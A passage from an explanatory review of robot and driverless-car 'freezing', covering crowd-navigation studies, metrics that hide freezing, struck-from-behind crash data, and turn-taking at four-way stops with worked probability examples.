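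This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a model of cooperation cures freezing, but the study had only two people in the room, so it did not reproduce the dense crowd in which Trautman and Krause expected freezing. It also did not measure a freezing rate, though the robot did get stuck near the tables in Michigan, where people reached round it to place their blocks. Forecast errors averaged between 0.9 and 1.5 metres in a space only 3.5 metres wide, so the study provides little evidence about how accurate forecasts would perform. CoHAN also updated its plan only 8 times a second, compared with 50 for the simplest forecasts.

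The results count most against assuming that people will do an equal share of the yielding. The Human Scene Transformer was trained on recordings of real pedestrians, who do not always cooperate equally, and people moved more smoothly around the robot using it than around robots that predicted they would stand still or keep going. Its advantage was modest, but it suggests that robots should estimate how much each person will yield instead of fixing the amount in advance.

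### When people prefer a robot that stops

There is some evidence that people like robots that stop, in which case a frozen robot may be following a norm rather than breaking one. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that people rated a stopping robot as both the most polite and the most trusted. The finding comes from a two-page conference paper, *Considering the bystander's perspective for indirect human-robot interaction* (Tsui, Desai and Yanco, 2010). *Look Further* describes the study as a web survey with video clips, in which four types of robot passed a person after stopping, after slowing down, at a neutral speed or fast. Fast passing came last on both ratings. The respondents were watching a screen, so the robot's stopping did not delay them.

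Shiba and colleagues ran a study with 42 employees of their company, a Toyota subsidiary that is developing a delivery robot for apartment buildings. Each participant walked alone for 15 metres along a mock corridor and met the robot. The robot either kept a constant speed, slowed down within 1.2 metres of the person, stopped at that distance, or moved to the left when the person was still 8 metres away. In head-on encounters, participants rated the early move as safer and smoother than the other three behaviours. They also rated it as more polite than slowing down or keeping a constant speed, but not significantly more polite than stopping. Shiba and colleagues claim in the abstract that moving early improved on stopping in all three ratings, but their results don't support this. At a blind corner, no behaviour was clearly best.

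The early move also took the robot 20 centimetres closer to the wall than the other behaviours did, so some of its advantage may have come from leaving more room. The robot detected people further away, and its designers wrote an operating norm into the planner's objective by adding a cost term that favoured keeping to the left, the usual side in Japan. The early move did not involve a model of mutual adjustment.

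Even in an empty corridor, not everyone liked the robot stopping. In an earlier pilot with 10 people, stopping 6 to 10 metres away was generally the least popular behaviour. One participant in the main study disliked a complete stop because "it also kind of stops me."

Stopping is polite in a sparse corridor because it is brief and it helps the other person, who sees that the robot has noticed them and walks past. The same rule would fail in a crowd. As a rough calculation, if a robot stops whenever anyone is within 1.2 metres, it needs a circle of about 4.5 square metres to be empty before it can move. If people are scattered at random, that circle is empty about 80% of the time with one person per 20 square metres, but only about 1% of the time with one person per square metre. At the higher density, the robot would hardly move, and anyone behind it would have to find a way round.

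Shiba and colleagues left crowds out of their study, and neither their experiment nor the survey by Tsui and colleagues measured how a stop affects people behind the robot. Their evidence supports stopping as a courtesy to one approaching person, but not standing still in a dense crowd, where the person who needs the robot to move may not be the one it stopped for.

### How a frozen robot can score well

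Freezing is easy to miss in published results because the usual measures were designed for other failures. A robot that stands still in a crowd may have no collisions, and one that hesitates for half a minute still counts as a success if it reaches its goal before the time limit. A low success rate can come from freezing, collisions or both.

Travel time can be the most misleading measure. Suppose one planner reaches its goal in 12 seconds in six runs out of ten and freezes in the other four, while another takes 15 seconds in all ten. Averaging only the completed runs makes the planner that freezes look faster. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues averaged travel time this way. Counting each frozen run as a time limit of, for example, 90 seconds would raise the first planner's average to 43 seconds, but that figure depends on the limit.

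Measures of social behaviour can hide freezing too. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), Fang, Xiao and colleagues tested a four-legged robot among people who were chatting, queuing, taking photographs or cleaning a glass wall. They measured how long the robot spent in places where it would interrupt people, such as between two people in conversation. In the scene with people walking and talking, two of the planners scored a perfect zero on this measure but never reached the goal within 90 seconds. One of them made the robot stop and turn on the spot in front of a pedestrian, blocking their way.

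Some researchers measure freezing directly, but they define it differently. Zhang and colleagues count the share of time steps in which the robot's speed is below a threshold. This includes short hesitations but also warranted stops, and it misses a robot that keeps moving on a needless detour. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues count the share of attempts in which the robot is stuck or oscillating for more than 10 seconds, which includes wavering but leaves out shorter halts. They tested with a single simulated pedestrian, who in the hardest version started 3 metres away, walked up to the robot and stopped in front of it. Their planner, Frozone, never froze there, while all three planners they compared it with froze every time. In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, Frozone reached its goal in only 60% of attempts, and the paper gives no freezing rate for that test.

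Neither definition depends on whether a usable path existed. Trautman and Patel's comparison with the path a person had taken through the same crowd comes closer to testing this, but it requires recordings of real people.

Human ratings are an alternative to these measures, but they are expensive to collect. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to rate animations of 24 real robot runs and compared the ratings with eleven standard measures. Distance from people, time to the goal and average speed followed the ratings best, while the measures captured smoothness poorly. None of the eleven measures counts how often the robot stops. They also found that a set of five measures grouped the runs much more like the raters did than all eleven together did. But they picked that set from 2,047 possible combinations, and with only 24 runs, some of the agreement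 may be luck.

Most of the figures for freezing itself come from simulation, including all of those from Zhang and colleagues and the published results from Shi and colleagues. One planner allows a rough check of such figures against a real robot. The method that Shi and colleagues call GST-RL comes from the same 2023 paper as one of the planners Fang and colleagues put on their robot. In simulation it reached its goal in 83% to 90% of cases. On the real robot it failed to reach its goal within 90 seconds in three of the four scenes, and in the fourth it hit a ladder. The comparison is loose, because Fang and colleagues ran only three trials per scene and their scenes included activities that the simulator lacks. They report that the robot avoided the people talking and taking photographs, but then veered off sharply and never reached its goal. Measuring only the time a robot stands still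 could have missed this failure.

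## Driverless cars struck from behind

A robot that freezes in a crowd usually just causes a delay. A car that stops where other drivers don't expect it to can also cause a crash, because the vehicle behind may not stop in time. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving their driverless cars, so there are years of records of driverless cars being struck from behind. These crashes are common, but it is harder to tell from the records how many were related to the way the driverless car stopped.

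In the early California reports, the driverless car was struck from behind in 73% of crashes in autonomous mode, according to *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021). Goodall read 256 reports that companies filed between October 2014 and March 2020, while they were still testing their cars.

The 73% may be too high. Companies marked 88 of the reports as manual driving, which leaves 168. Goodall's 122 struck-from-behind crashes are 73% of those 168. But he found that in 31 of the 88, the car had been driving itself until just before the crash. His 122 crashes include 18 of those 31, while the 168 appear to include none. The share is 61% if all 31 are included in both counts, and 62% if all are left out.

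A high share of crashes from behind can also reflect a low rate of other crashes. Goodall cites a 2017 comparison by Teoh and Kidd in which Google's cars had 9.7 crashes per million miles and were struck from behind in 7.1 of them. Human drivers had 27.6 and were struck from behind in 2.7. If Google's cars had been struck from behind only as often as human drivers were, those crashes would still have made up about half of the cars' total.

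### Comparing rates with human drivers

Drivers don't report many minor crashes, but California required driverless car companies to report every crash, however slight. One early study compared 21.2 crashes per million miles for Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, with a statewide police figure of 0.5. Most of that gap probably came from the difference in reporting.

Goodall avoided this problem by using a naturalistic driving study, SHRP 2, in which cameras and motion sensors recorded more than 3,500 volunteers in their own cars from 2012 to 2014. The sensors could pick up bumps that drivers never reported. The study overrepresented young and old drivers, so he weighted each age group to match its share of licensed drivers. He took the driverless cars' mileage from the companies' annual filings and calculated the uncertainty with a Poisson distribution, the usual model for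 counts of rare events.

| Cars | Struck-from-behind crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless, all companies | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Human-driven, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Waymo, mostly in suburban Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Human-driven, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |
| Cruise, mostly in downtown San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Human-driven, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |

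Overall, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind 4.8 times as often as they hit human-driven ones. Excluding crashes just after a handover to manual control lowers the driverless rate to 14.5, still far above the human rate. But much of the difference comes from where the cars drove. In business and industrial areas, Waymo's rate was only 1.4 times the human rate, a difference that could be due to chance.

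Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was struck from behind at 6.6 times the human rate in urban areas. The urban figure rests on fewer than five crashes after weighting. Goodall notes in his poster on the study that the urban roads in SHRP 2 looked less dense than San Francisco, so he could not rule out that the city itself explained Cruise's rate.

### Newer records

Those figures describe test fleets from before 2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has since collected reports nationwide. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), written for the agency, analysed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Of the 1,437 that involved light vehicles, 31% were rear-end crashes, and in 97% of those the other vehicle ran into the driverless car. *Collision Patterns and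 Reporting Blind Spots* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 970 California reports and classed 266 as rear-end crashes in which the driverless car had stopped.

| Analysis | Period | Which crashes are in the total | Which count as struck from behind | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodall | 2014–2020 | California, autonomous mode | Driverless car stopped or moving | 73% |
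| Wiacek | 2021–2025 | United States, light vehicles, automation on within 30 seconds of the crash | Driverless car stopped or moving | About 30% |
| Alam and colleagues | 2014–2026 | California, any driving mode | Driverless car stopped | 27% |

The difference between 73% and 27% is not evidence of a decline, because Alam and colleagues leave out cars that were still rolling when the other vehicle hit them, and their total includes cars under manual control. Their period also covers all of Goodall's, so the two sets of reports overlap.

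Driverless cars now also work as robotaxis, and when they stop at the kerb to pick up passengers, other drivers scrape past them or reverse into them. In Wiacek's analysis, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 21% of light-vehicle crashes. Another 20% fell into a miscellaneous group, mostly other vehicles backing into the driverless car. More crashes of these kinds lower the share in which the driverless car is struck from behind, even if the number of struck-from-behind crashes per mile stays the same.

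*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed study comparing crash rates by crash type. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to January 2025, and relies on mileage that the company published. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes overall that caused an injury or set off an airbag than human drivers did. According to the news site ScienceBlog, they were also significantly less likely to rear-end other vehicles, but in Phoenix other vehicles rear-ended them slightly more often than they rear-ended human drivers.

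*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a newer study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that has been submitted to a journal. The researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged 78% of 736 incidents too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. The remaining incidents included 13 two-vehicle crashes in which someone ran into a Waymo from behind, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 0.26 per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers in the same areas. The researchers report in the abstract that Waymo's rate was 40% lower, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so the two rates could be about equal. The difference was much clearer for crashes overall, where Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

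These two studies leave out most minor bumps, where any extra struck-from-behind crashes would most likely show up. Teoh and colleagues considered only 14% of incidents involving a stopped driverless car serious enough to report, compared with 43% when the car was travelling at 11 to 24 mph.

The published counts give a rough upper limit on Waymo's rate of struck-from-behind crashes of every severity. Wiacek lists 256 such crashes of cars with no safety driver, and until June 2025 the federal rules covered almost any contact. Dividing 256 by Waymo's 56.7 million miles gives 4.5 per million. Waymo's true rate of reported crashes must be lower, because the 256 include other companies' cars and cover five more months of driving than the mileage does. Even 4.5 is below Goodall's human rates for urban and business areas, and about a quarter of his rate for the early driverless cars. This is hard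 to reconcile with a continuing excess as large as the one Goodall found. It doesn't prove that driverless cars are now struck less often than human-driven ones, because the human data come from other roads and an earlier decade.

### One second between two cars

The time a driver has to react when the vehicle ahead stops depends on headway, the time the following vehicle needs to cover the gap between them. Suppose two cars travel at 12 metres per second (27 mph), 12 metres apart, which is a headway of 1.0 second. The car in front brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, and stops in 2 seconds over 12 metres. The follower brakes equally hard after a reaction time of t seconds, during which it travels 12 × t metres.

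Both cars need the same 12 metres to stop, so only the reaction time uses up the gap between them. The follower stops with this much room to spare:

12 × (1.0 − t) metres

The follower hits the car in front only if its driver's reaction time is longer than the headway. If the driver reacts in 0.75 seconds, the follower stops 3 metres short of the car in front. If the driver takes 1.25 seconds, the follower needs 3 metres more than it has, and it hits the car in front at √(2 × 6 × 3) = 6 metres per second, or 13 mph.

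Those two reaction times are illustrative, but people generally react sooner to braking they expect. A driver who can see a red light may begin to slow before the car in front does, in which case the reaction time hardly matters. If the light is green and the road looks clear, the brake lights are the only warning, and the driver may take a moment to realise that the car ahead is stopping completely.

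How hard the front car brakes also matters. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead of 6, it travels 24 metres before stopping, and the follower can take as long as 2.0 seconds to react and still avoid a collision. A sudden stop for no visible reason is therefore worse in two ways, since the follower is likely to react later and has less time in which to react. (The safe-distance formulas that some planners use rest on similar arithmetic.)

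### Stopped or moving at the moment of impact

Goodall tried to separate badly chosen stops from harsh braking by checking whether the driverless car was moving when the other vehicle hit it. Other vehicles hit stopped driverless cars 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 times for stopped human-driven cars in business and industrial areas. For moving cars, the rates were 8.4 and 6.5, not a significant difference. He concluded that if the driverless cars' behaviour was contributing to the collisions, the likelier problem was when and where they stopped rather than how hard they braked.

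The worked example shows a weakness in this reasoning. The follower who reacts after 1.25 seconds hits the front car 2.25 seconds after it began to brake, when it has been stationary for a quarter of a second. At these speeds and distances, any follower who brakes within 2 seconds either stops in time or hits a stationary car. Crash records would then show the driverless car as stopped, even if its sudden hard braking caused the crash.

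Goodall's totals also combine two companies with opposite patterns. Waymo's cars had stopped in 37 of 47 struck-from-behind crashes, but Cruise's in only 20 of 67. Splitting each company's overall rate in those proportions gives approximate separate rates:

| Cars | Stopped when hit, per million miles | Moving when hit, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Human-driven, business and industrial areas | 1.8 | 6.5 |
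| Cruise | 13 | 31 |
| Human-driven, urban areas | 0.0 | 6.9 |

Waymo's record fits his conclusion, because other vehicles hit its moving cars less often than they hit moving human-driven ones, and the excess was entirely in crashes after the car had stopped. Cruise's record does not fit, because the rate for its moving cars is well above 18.3, the top of the interval for human drivers in urban areas. Unexpected slowing remains a possible explanation for that rate, as does San Francisco's traffic.

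The comparison also depends on the human baseline. In SHRP 2, only about 20% of the human-driven cars struck from behind had stopped. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) instead took the baseline from a national sample of police-reported crashes and found that 65% of human-driven cars struck from behind were stationary, compared with 52% of automated ones, the reverse of Goodall's result. In Wiacek's analysis, 78% of the cars without a safety driver had stopped, but that figure includes minor bumps, which police data largely miss.

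The two human figures may differ because police attend more serious crashes. Police may also record a car that has just braked to a halt as stopped, while the SHRP 2 analysts could see the braking on video. Jang takes the lower driverless figure as a sign that abrupt braking was not making other vehicles hit these cars more often. But a car that brakes abruptly can be stopped or still moving when it is hit, depending on how close the vehicle behind was and how quickly its driver reacted, so the measure is weak evidence either way.

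### What the cars were stopping for

The reason for a stop is a better guide to whether the driver behind could have expected it. Li, Wang and colleagues examined 322 California crashes in autonomous mode in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025). The car in front had stopped in 105 of them and was slowing in another 35. They then looked for circumstances that often occurred together in the rear-end crashes. Some of the links they found are close to circular, since a car recorded as waiting at a signal will nearly always be recorded as stopped, but the links still show which kinds of stops recur.

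The most common situation was a stop at a traffic signal, in about 17% of the crashes analysed. A driverless car has to stop at a red light, and so does the driver behind, who can see the light too. A driver who hits the stopped car most likely wasn't looking or was following too closely, and a more assertive driverless car would not have helped.

About 7% involved a car that was turning right and had stopped to give way. This stop is often warranted too, for example when someone is on the crossing, but it can still be hard for the driver behind to predict. The car in front blocks part of the view, so the driver behind may not see the reason for the stop. A driver who also wants to turn right may be looking left for a gap in the traffic and, once one appears, may assume that the car in front has gone.

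Another 4% happened on ramps outside peak hours, when the car had stopped to let traffic on the main road pass before merging. Many drivers on a ramp expect the car ahead to keep rolling into a gap, especially in light traffic. The stop was warranted if there was no gap large enough for a careful driver to take. Otherwise it was unnecessary, and a missing operating norm may be part of the cause. Li and colleagues don't give gap sizes for these crashes, so their results don't show which stops were warranted.

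In about 3%, the car was going straight at night and slowed to give way. A driver behind might see only brake lights on a road that looked clear, though again the driverless car may have had a good reason that the driver couldn't see.

Stops that look most like freezing are rare in the records. Among 472 cases with a stopped driverless car, Alam and colleagues classed only 23 as stops for an obstruction or out of uncertainty. But each case could go into only one group, and 269 went into a group for rear-end crashes. A car that stopped because its planner was uncertain and was then struck from behind could easily have been put in that larger group.

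Crash coding can also omit why a car stopped. Teoh and colleagues recorded a crash as involving a pedestrian only if there was contact with one. If a driverless car braked for someone on a crossing and the vehicle behind hit it, they would code the crash as an ordinary rear-end crash.

### Weighing the explanations

Inattentive drivers contribute to most rear-end crashes, but they follow human-driven cars too. Inattention can explain a higher rate of these crashes for driverless cars only if drivers pay less attention behind them, perhaps because they are staring at the roof sensors, or if driverless cars stop more often, which gives inattentive drivers more chances to hit them.

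City driving is a better-supported explanation. It accounts for most of the gap between Waymo's early rate and the human average, and possibly some of Cruise's. A comparison within one city would be a stronger test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Chen and Shladover (2024) that compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, supervised driverless cars, driverless Waymos and driverless Cruises. The same comparison, limited to struck-from-behind crashes, would remove most of the difference between cities, but not between streets or times of day.

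How often a car stops in city driving also depends partly on how the car behaves. Goodall cites observers who noted that driverless cars came to a complete stop at stop signs and before turning right on red. If they make twice as many full stops per mile as the drivers around them, and each stop carries the same risk, other vehicles will hit them twice as often per mile. Some of the extra stops happen because the cars obey a written rule that other drivers routinely bend. Goodall had no crash figures for human drivers making either manoeuvre, so he could not measure the effect.

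Driverless fleets report crashes more fully than human drivers do, which can make any comparison with police data misleading. This is a weaker objection to Goodall's comparison, because the SHRP 2 sensors did not depend on drivers' reports. The sensors may still have missed very light contacts that companies had to declare.

Unexpected stopping or braking could explain what remains of the early excess, which is Waymo's crashes while stopped and Cruise's while moving. The evidence for this is indirect, mostly that the other explanations don't account for the whole excess. For Waymo's current cars, no clear excess remains. They may now stop more predictably, or other drivers may have got used to them, but it's impossible to tell which from crash rates alone.

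Better data would separate these explanations. An investigator would need the speeds of both cars and the distance between them over the last ten seconds or so, the moment each began to brake, and what was in front of the driverless car. With enough crashes, the explanations predict different patterns:

- If inattention is the cause, many followers will hit a car that has been standing for several seconds, often without braking.
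- If it is city driving, the excess per mile will disappear when researchers compare crashes per stop on the same streets.
- If it is reporting, the excess will be confined to contacts with little or no damage.
- If it is unexpected braking, followers will tend to brake late and hit within a few seconds of the car starting to slow, and the excess will be concentrated in stops with no visible cause.

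The public forms seldom contain enough information for this. Alam and colleagues could not recover the driverless car's speed from 76% of the California reports, or the other party's speed from 88%. Companies probably have much of the missing information, because their cars record their own braking and usually have sensors that cover the road behind.

### Fault and predictability

Legal fault in a rear-end crash usually falls on the driver behind, who has a duty to keep a safe distance. Alam and colleagues found the same pattern in the California reports, where 83% of all crashes were attributed to the other party. They caution that this figure reflects reported blame, not established cause. The companies write the reports, and their wording can influence how people or software classify a crash. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other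 vehicle, but Jang's language model, using the companies' descriptions, classified only 7 of them that way.

Even an accurate finding of fault doesn't show whether the stop was predictable. Fault depends on whether the follower drove with enough care, while a stop is predictable if an attentive driver in the follower's position would have expected it. In the worked example, the follower who needs 1.25 seconds was too close at a headway of 1.0 second, and would probably be at fault whether the car in front had braked for a child or for a plastic bag. The designers, though, have something to fix only if it braked for the bag.

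Teoh and colleagues tried to judge which vehicle contributed most to a crash separately from which one hit the other. Of the 53 front-to-rear crashes serious enough that someone might have reported them, the driverless car hit the other vehicle in 3 (about 6%) but was definitely or possibly the main contributor in 7 (13%). So in at least 4 crashes, the driverless car may have been the main contributor even though the other vehicle hit it. The numbers are small and the judgements subjective, but they show that a car struck from behind may still have caused the crash.

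Fault is also a poor guide to how many crashes a fleet will have. Suppose that one following driver in 10,000 is too close or reacts too slowly to avoid a crash when the car ahead brakes hard, and that a fleet makes 1,000 needless hard stops a day. The fleet will have a crash about every ten days, and the following driver will be at fault each time. Halving the needless stops would halve the crashes, even if people followed just as they do now. But if the planner's objective penalises only the crashes for which the company is liable, it does nothing to reduce those stops.

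Some of these crashes may still be worth accepting. Goodall points out that most crashes involving driverless cars happen at low speed and do little damage, and that many minor crashes may be preferable to a few severe ones. A car that brakes for a possible pedestrian risks a dented bumper to avoid killing someone. Whether it should brake depends on how likely the shape is to be a person and how likely the driver behind is to stop in time. Knowing who was at fault in a crash does not establish either likelihood.

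## Cars stuck at four-way stops

Drivers expect a car to stop at a four-way stop, whereas a sudden stop on an open road surprises the driver behind. The difficulty at a four-way stop is in starting again. The junction has a stop sign on every approach and no main road, so drivers have to take turns. According to *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, 2016), the written rule is that cars cross in the order they arrive, and if there is a conflict, the car on the right goes first.

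### What the rule leaves open

The rule depends on knowing who arrived first. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, social scientists whom Nissan hired to study how road users deal with one another, ask what counts as arrival when cars stop at different distances from their lines, or keep rolling. A driverless car could time two arrivals to a fraction of a second, but the order is only useful if the other driver agrees on it. If the driverless car reached its line 0.2 seconds before another car, the other driver might well think they had tied, or that the driverless car was second.

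The tie-break also doesn't cover every tie. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the New York driver's manual, which tells the driver on the left to yield when two cars stop at the same time at right angles to each other. This doesn't cover two cars that face each other, and if both want to turn left, Yang and colleagues consider the right of way ambiguous. If four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so the rule doesn't let any of them go first. This can't happen with three cars, because one always has nobody on its right. Yang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that drivers pay more attention to order of arrival in some places and to right of way in others.

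Drivers also break the order in ways that other drivers accept. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin call one of these "piggybacking". Suppose a red car is crossing the junction and blocks a blue car, which is next in line. A yellow car that arrived after the blue one crosses at the same time as the red one. It jumps the queue but delays nobody, because the blue car could not have used the gap. Nissan's engineers were keen to program this because their software already kept track of the queue. Waving is harder to program. In one of the team's recordings, a pedestrian waves a driver on, the driver waves back, and the pedestrian and her companion cross first.

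### The Google car that waited

*Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem* (Richtel and Dougherty, 2015), a New York Times report, describes the best-known case of a driverless car stuck at a four-way stop. The Google test car could not get through because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage.

The article appeared in September 2015, but the test took place in 2009, and Google had changed the software well before publication. *IROS gets earful on Google's self-driving cars* (2011) covers a conference talk in which two of the project's leaders, Sebastian Thrun and Chris Urmson, described how the car behaved at a four-way intersection. The car yielded according to the rules of the road, but if other drivers did not reciprocate, it moved forward a little to show it intended to go. Urmson said the car could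 not drive in the real world without this kind of behaviour.

A year later Anthony Levandowski, one of the lead engineers, gave a similar account in *Yes, Driverless Cars Know the Way to San Jose* (2012). He said four-way stops had been really difficult because the Google car had to be somewhat assertive, moving slightly into the junction to see how other cars reacted. It would still yield if another car tried to enter out of turn. In 2015 a company spokeswoman, Courtney Hohne, described much the same behaviour to the Times reporters as part of Google's work at the time to smooth out how its cars dealt with people.

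Google made other changes of this kind around the same time. In July 2015, Urmson said the cars were "a little more cautious than they need to be" (Groden, 2015, *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you*). Jalopnik's *Google Is Training Self-Driving Cars To Mimic Human Driving Tendencies* reported that the cars would copy other drivers who treated a junction with a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. The company also taught them to keep to the right-hand edge of a wide lane before turning right, so that traffic could pass on the left. The project's own account (Waymo, 2016) called this respecting "the spirit of the road" as well as the letter of the traffic code.

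These changes did not immediately make the cars easy to follow. 9to5Google reported that the software already let the cars edge forward at four-way stops, but that some local drivers still found the cars annoying because they kept moving and pausing at intersections.

### Going or waiting as a game

A simple game shows how a car can get stuck even when its arithmetic is correct. Two vehicles have stopped at the junction, and each can go or wait. The table gives the penalty to one of them, "this car", for each combination of choices. One unit is the delay from letting one vehicle through first.

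| | Other driver goes | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | C | 0 |
| This car waits | 1 | 2 |

C is the penalty for a collision. The penalty is larger when both cars wait than when this car lets the other through, because if both wait, neither makes any progress. The numbers are invented, as in the earlier example of the robot in a crowd.

Let p be the chance that the other driver goes. The expected costs are then

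going: p × C

waiting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p

This car should go only if p × C is less than 2 − p, which rearranges to

p < 2 / (C + 1)

If the penalty for a collision is 100 units, the car should go only when the chance that the other driver goes is below about 2%. If the penalty is 10,000 units, the limit is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

Suppose the planner sets p at 5% or more for any vehicle that has just crept forward. With C at 100, the penalty for going is at least 5 units and the penalty for waiting is less than 2, so the car waits. The other driver sees that it has not moved and creeps further, and the planner's comparison gives the same result. In practice that driver will soon go, but then the next one in the queue pulls up to the line and starts creeping. If there is always somebody creeping, the car waits indefinitely.

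As with the robot in a crowd, raising the cost of delay is a poor remedy. With C at 10,000 and p at 5%, the car would go only if the cost of a double wait rose from 2 to about 526. It would then enter the junction while its planner still estimated a 1 in 20 chance of a collision.

The mistake is using the same p whether the driverless car goes or waits. A driver who creeps forward is likely to go if the driverless car stays put, but much less likely to go if it visibly sets off. Suppose the chance is 90% if it waits and 0.5% if it goes. With C at 100, the expected loss is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 from going and 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 from waiting, so the car should go. A planner that uses 90% for both calculates an expected loss of 90 from going, so it waits. This is the same independence assumption as in the crowd case, applied to two cars. Some planners avoid it by predicting how others would respond to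 each move.

The game is not a reconstruction of the 2009 software, and Richtel and Dougherty's description would also fit a simple rule that the car must not enter until every other vehicle has stopped. In either case the halt looks like a specification failure, because a careful human driver would have got through and there is no sign that the car misperceived anything. The other vehicles really were moving. Forecasting each driver alone more accurately would not have helped, because the car would have correctly predicted that the others would go if it stayed put, and it would have kept waiting.

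A cyclist in Austin, Texas, stopped another Google car in a similar way in 2015, but the cause was probably different. The car had reached the stop line a fraction of a second before him, so he waited for it to go, he wrote in an account quoted by road.cc. He was doing a trackstand, balancing on his stationary bicycle by rocking it slightly back and forth. Each time he moved forward an inch or so, the car stopped again, according to 9to5Google. A better forecast of the cyclist's movement might have fixed this without a norm for taking turns, because a trackstanding rider is generally not setting off, whatever the car does. Google said it welcomed the incident because it helped the software learn how cyclists behave.

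### How edging forward helps

A planner can't simply assume that everybody will give way. Edging forward lets the car find out whether a particular driver will.

Suppose the planner starts with p at 20%. The car moves forward half a metre and its sensors track the other vehicle for a second. Of drivers who intend to go, say 2% stay still during that second. Of drivers who intend to give way, 90% do. If the other driver stays still, the chance that they will go falls to

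(0.20 × 0.02) / (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.55%

This is below the 2% limit for C = 100, so the car should now go, but it is still too high for C = 10,000. If the car edges forward again and the driver again stays still, the same calculation gives about 0.012%, which is low enough for both values of C. If the driver instead moves forward after the car first edges forward, p rises to 71% and the car should wait.

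Edging forward can also lower p by changing what the other driver does. A driver who was undecided, or about to go, may hold back on seeing the car move. If the other driver goes anyway, a car moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 8 centimetres once the brakes are on. Levandowski's car could therefore edge forward to take its turn and still yield to anyone who went first.

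The second calculation is too optimistic because it treats the two seconds of stillness as independent pieces of evidence. A driver looking at a phone may sit still through both and then set off without checking. If that is true of one stationary driver in 1,000, edging forward cannot bring p below 0.1%. That is low enough for the car to go when C is 100, but not when C is 10,000. With C that high, the planner would have to keep the car slow enough that it could still stop during part of the crossing, which makes a collision less likely and less severe even if the other driver goes.

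Other drivers also have to notice the movement. Vice describes a video, analysed by the computer scientist Barry Brown, in which a driverless car doesn't creep far enough into a four-way stop, and the other driver doesn't realise it is about to go. The planner would be wrong to treat that driver's behaviour as a response to the car's attempt to go first.

Edging forward and then stopping is also risky. A Google report copied by autoevolution describes how a prototype stopped at a junction in Palo Alto in April 2016, edged forward before a right turn to get a better view of traffic from the left, stopped again, and was involved in a collision. The car was edging forward to see rather than to claim its turn to go, but other drivers cannot easily tell the difference.

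### Watching cars take turns

Most of the observational research at these junctions is close study of video. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin's team set up fixed cameras at city intersections, interviewed people there, and travelled with drivers and pedestrians who later reviewed the recordings with them. In this way they found piggybacking, which they saw "with some frequency" at stop intersections, though they do not give a count.

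Vinkhuyzen later worked with Brown and Mathias Broth on *The Halting Problem* (2023), a study of driverless cars in ordinary traffic. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos (University of Copenhagen, 2023). Brown wrote in The Conversation that halting was the cars' most common behaviour in unusual situations, but that they also halted in very ordinary ones, such as a four-way stop where another driver was slow to enter. In the terms of the game, the car and the other driver were both waiting, and a human in the car's place would probably have gestured or gone first.

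Brown has since filmed driverless cars in the United States. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he reports that they stop at a four-way intersection and then take a very long time to go. Sometimes they start at the same time as another car and stop again, which leaves the other driver unsure whether they are going. He attributes these problems to timing. People watch for a car to move or slow slightly, treat that as a signal of what it will do next, and react very quickly. His colleague Hannah Pelikan adds that if people make space for a car, it should be able to accelerate quickly and take the opportunity.

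A car can respond too late to use a gap that its planner identified correctly. If a driver gives way and the car takes three seconds to respond, the driver may decide the car isn't going and set off. The planner's estimate of p was correct at first but is now out of date.

These studies show how the failure happens but not how often, because people choose which videos to put on YouTube and researchers then look for moments of trouble. Calculating a rate would require a record of every encounter at a set of junctions, including the smooth ones, with the times each vehicle arrived and entered. The *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) may be a step towards this. It has a separate category for four-way stops, defined as junctions where four stop signs form the corners of a four-sided shape.

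To test turn-taking, Yang and colleagues had fifty New York drivers wear virtual-reality headsets and meet a driverless car at simulated junctions, 12 times each. The car matched its speed to theirs so that both would arrive at about the same time. It then followed one of three policies: slow down on the approach whatever the driver did, go straight through regardless, or keep responding to the driver. A neural network trained on encounters between pairs of human drivers made the responsive car's decisions. People hesitated less and felt less stress with the responsive car than with the other two.

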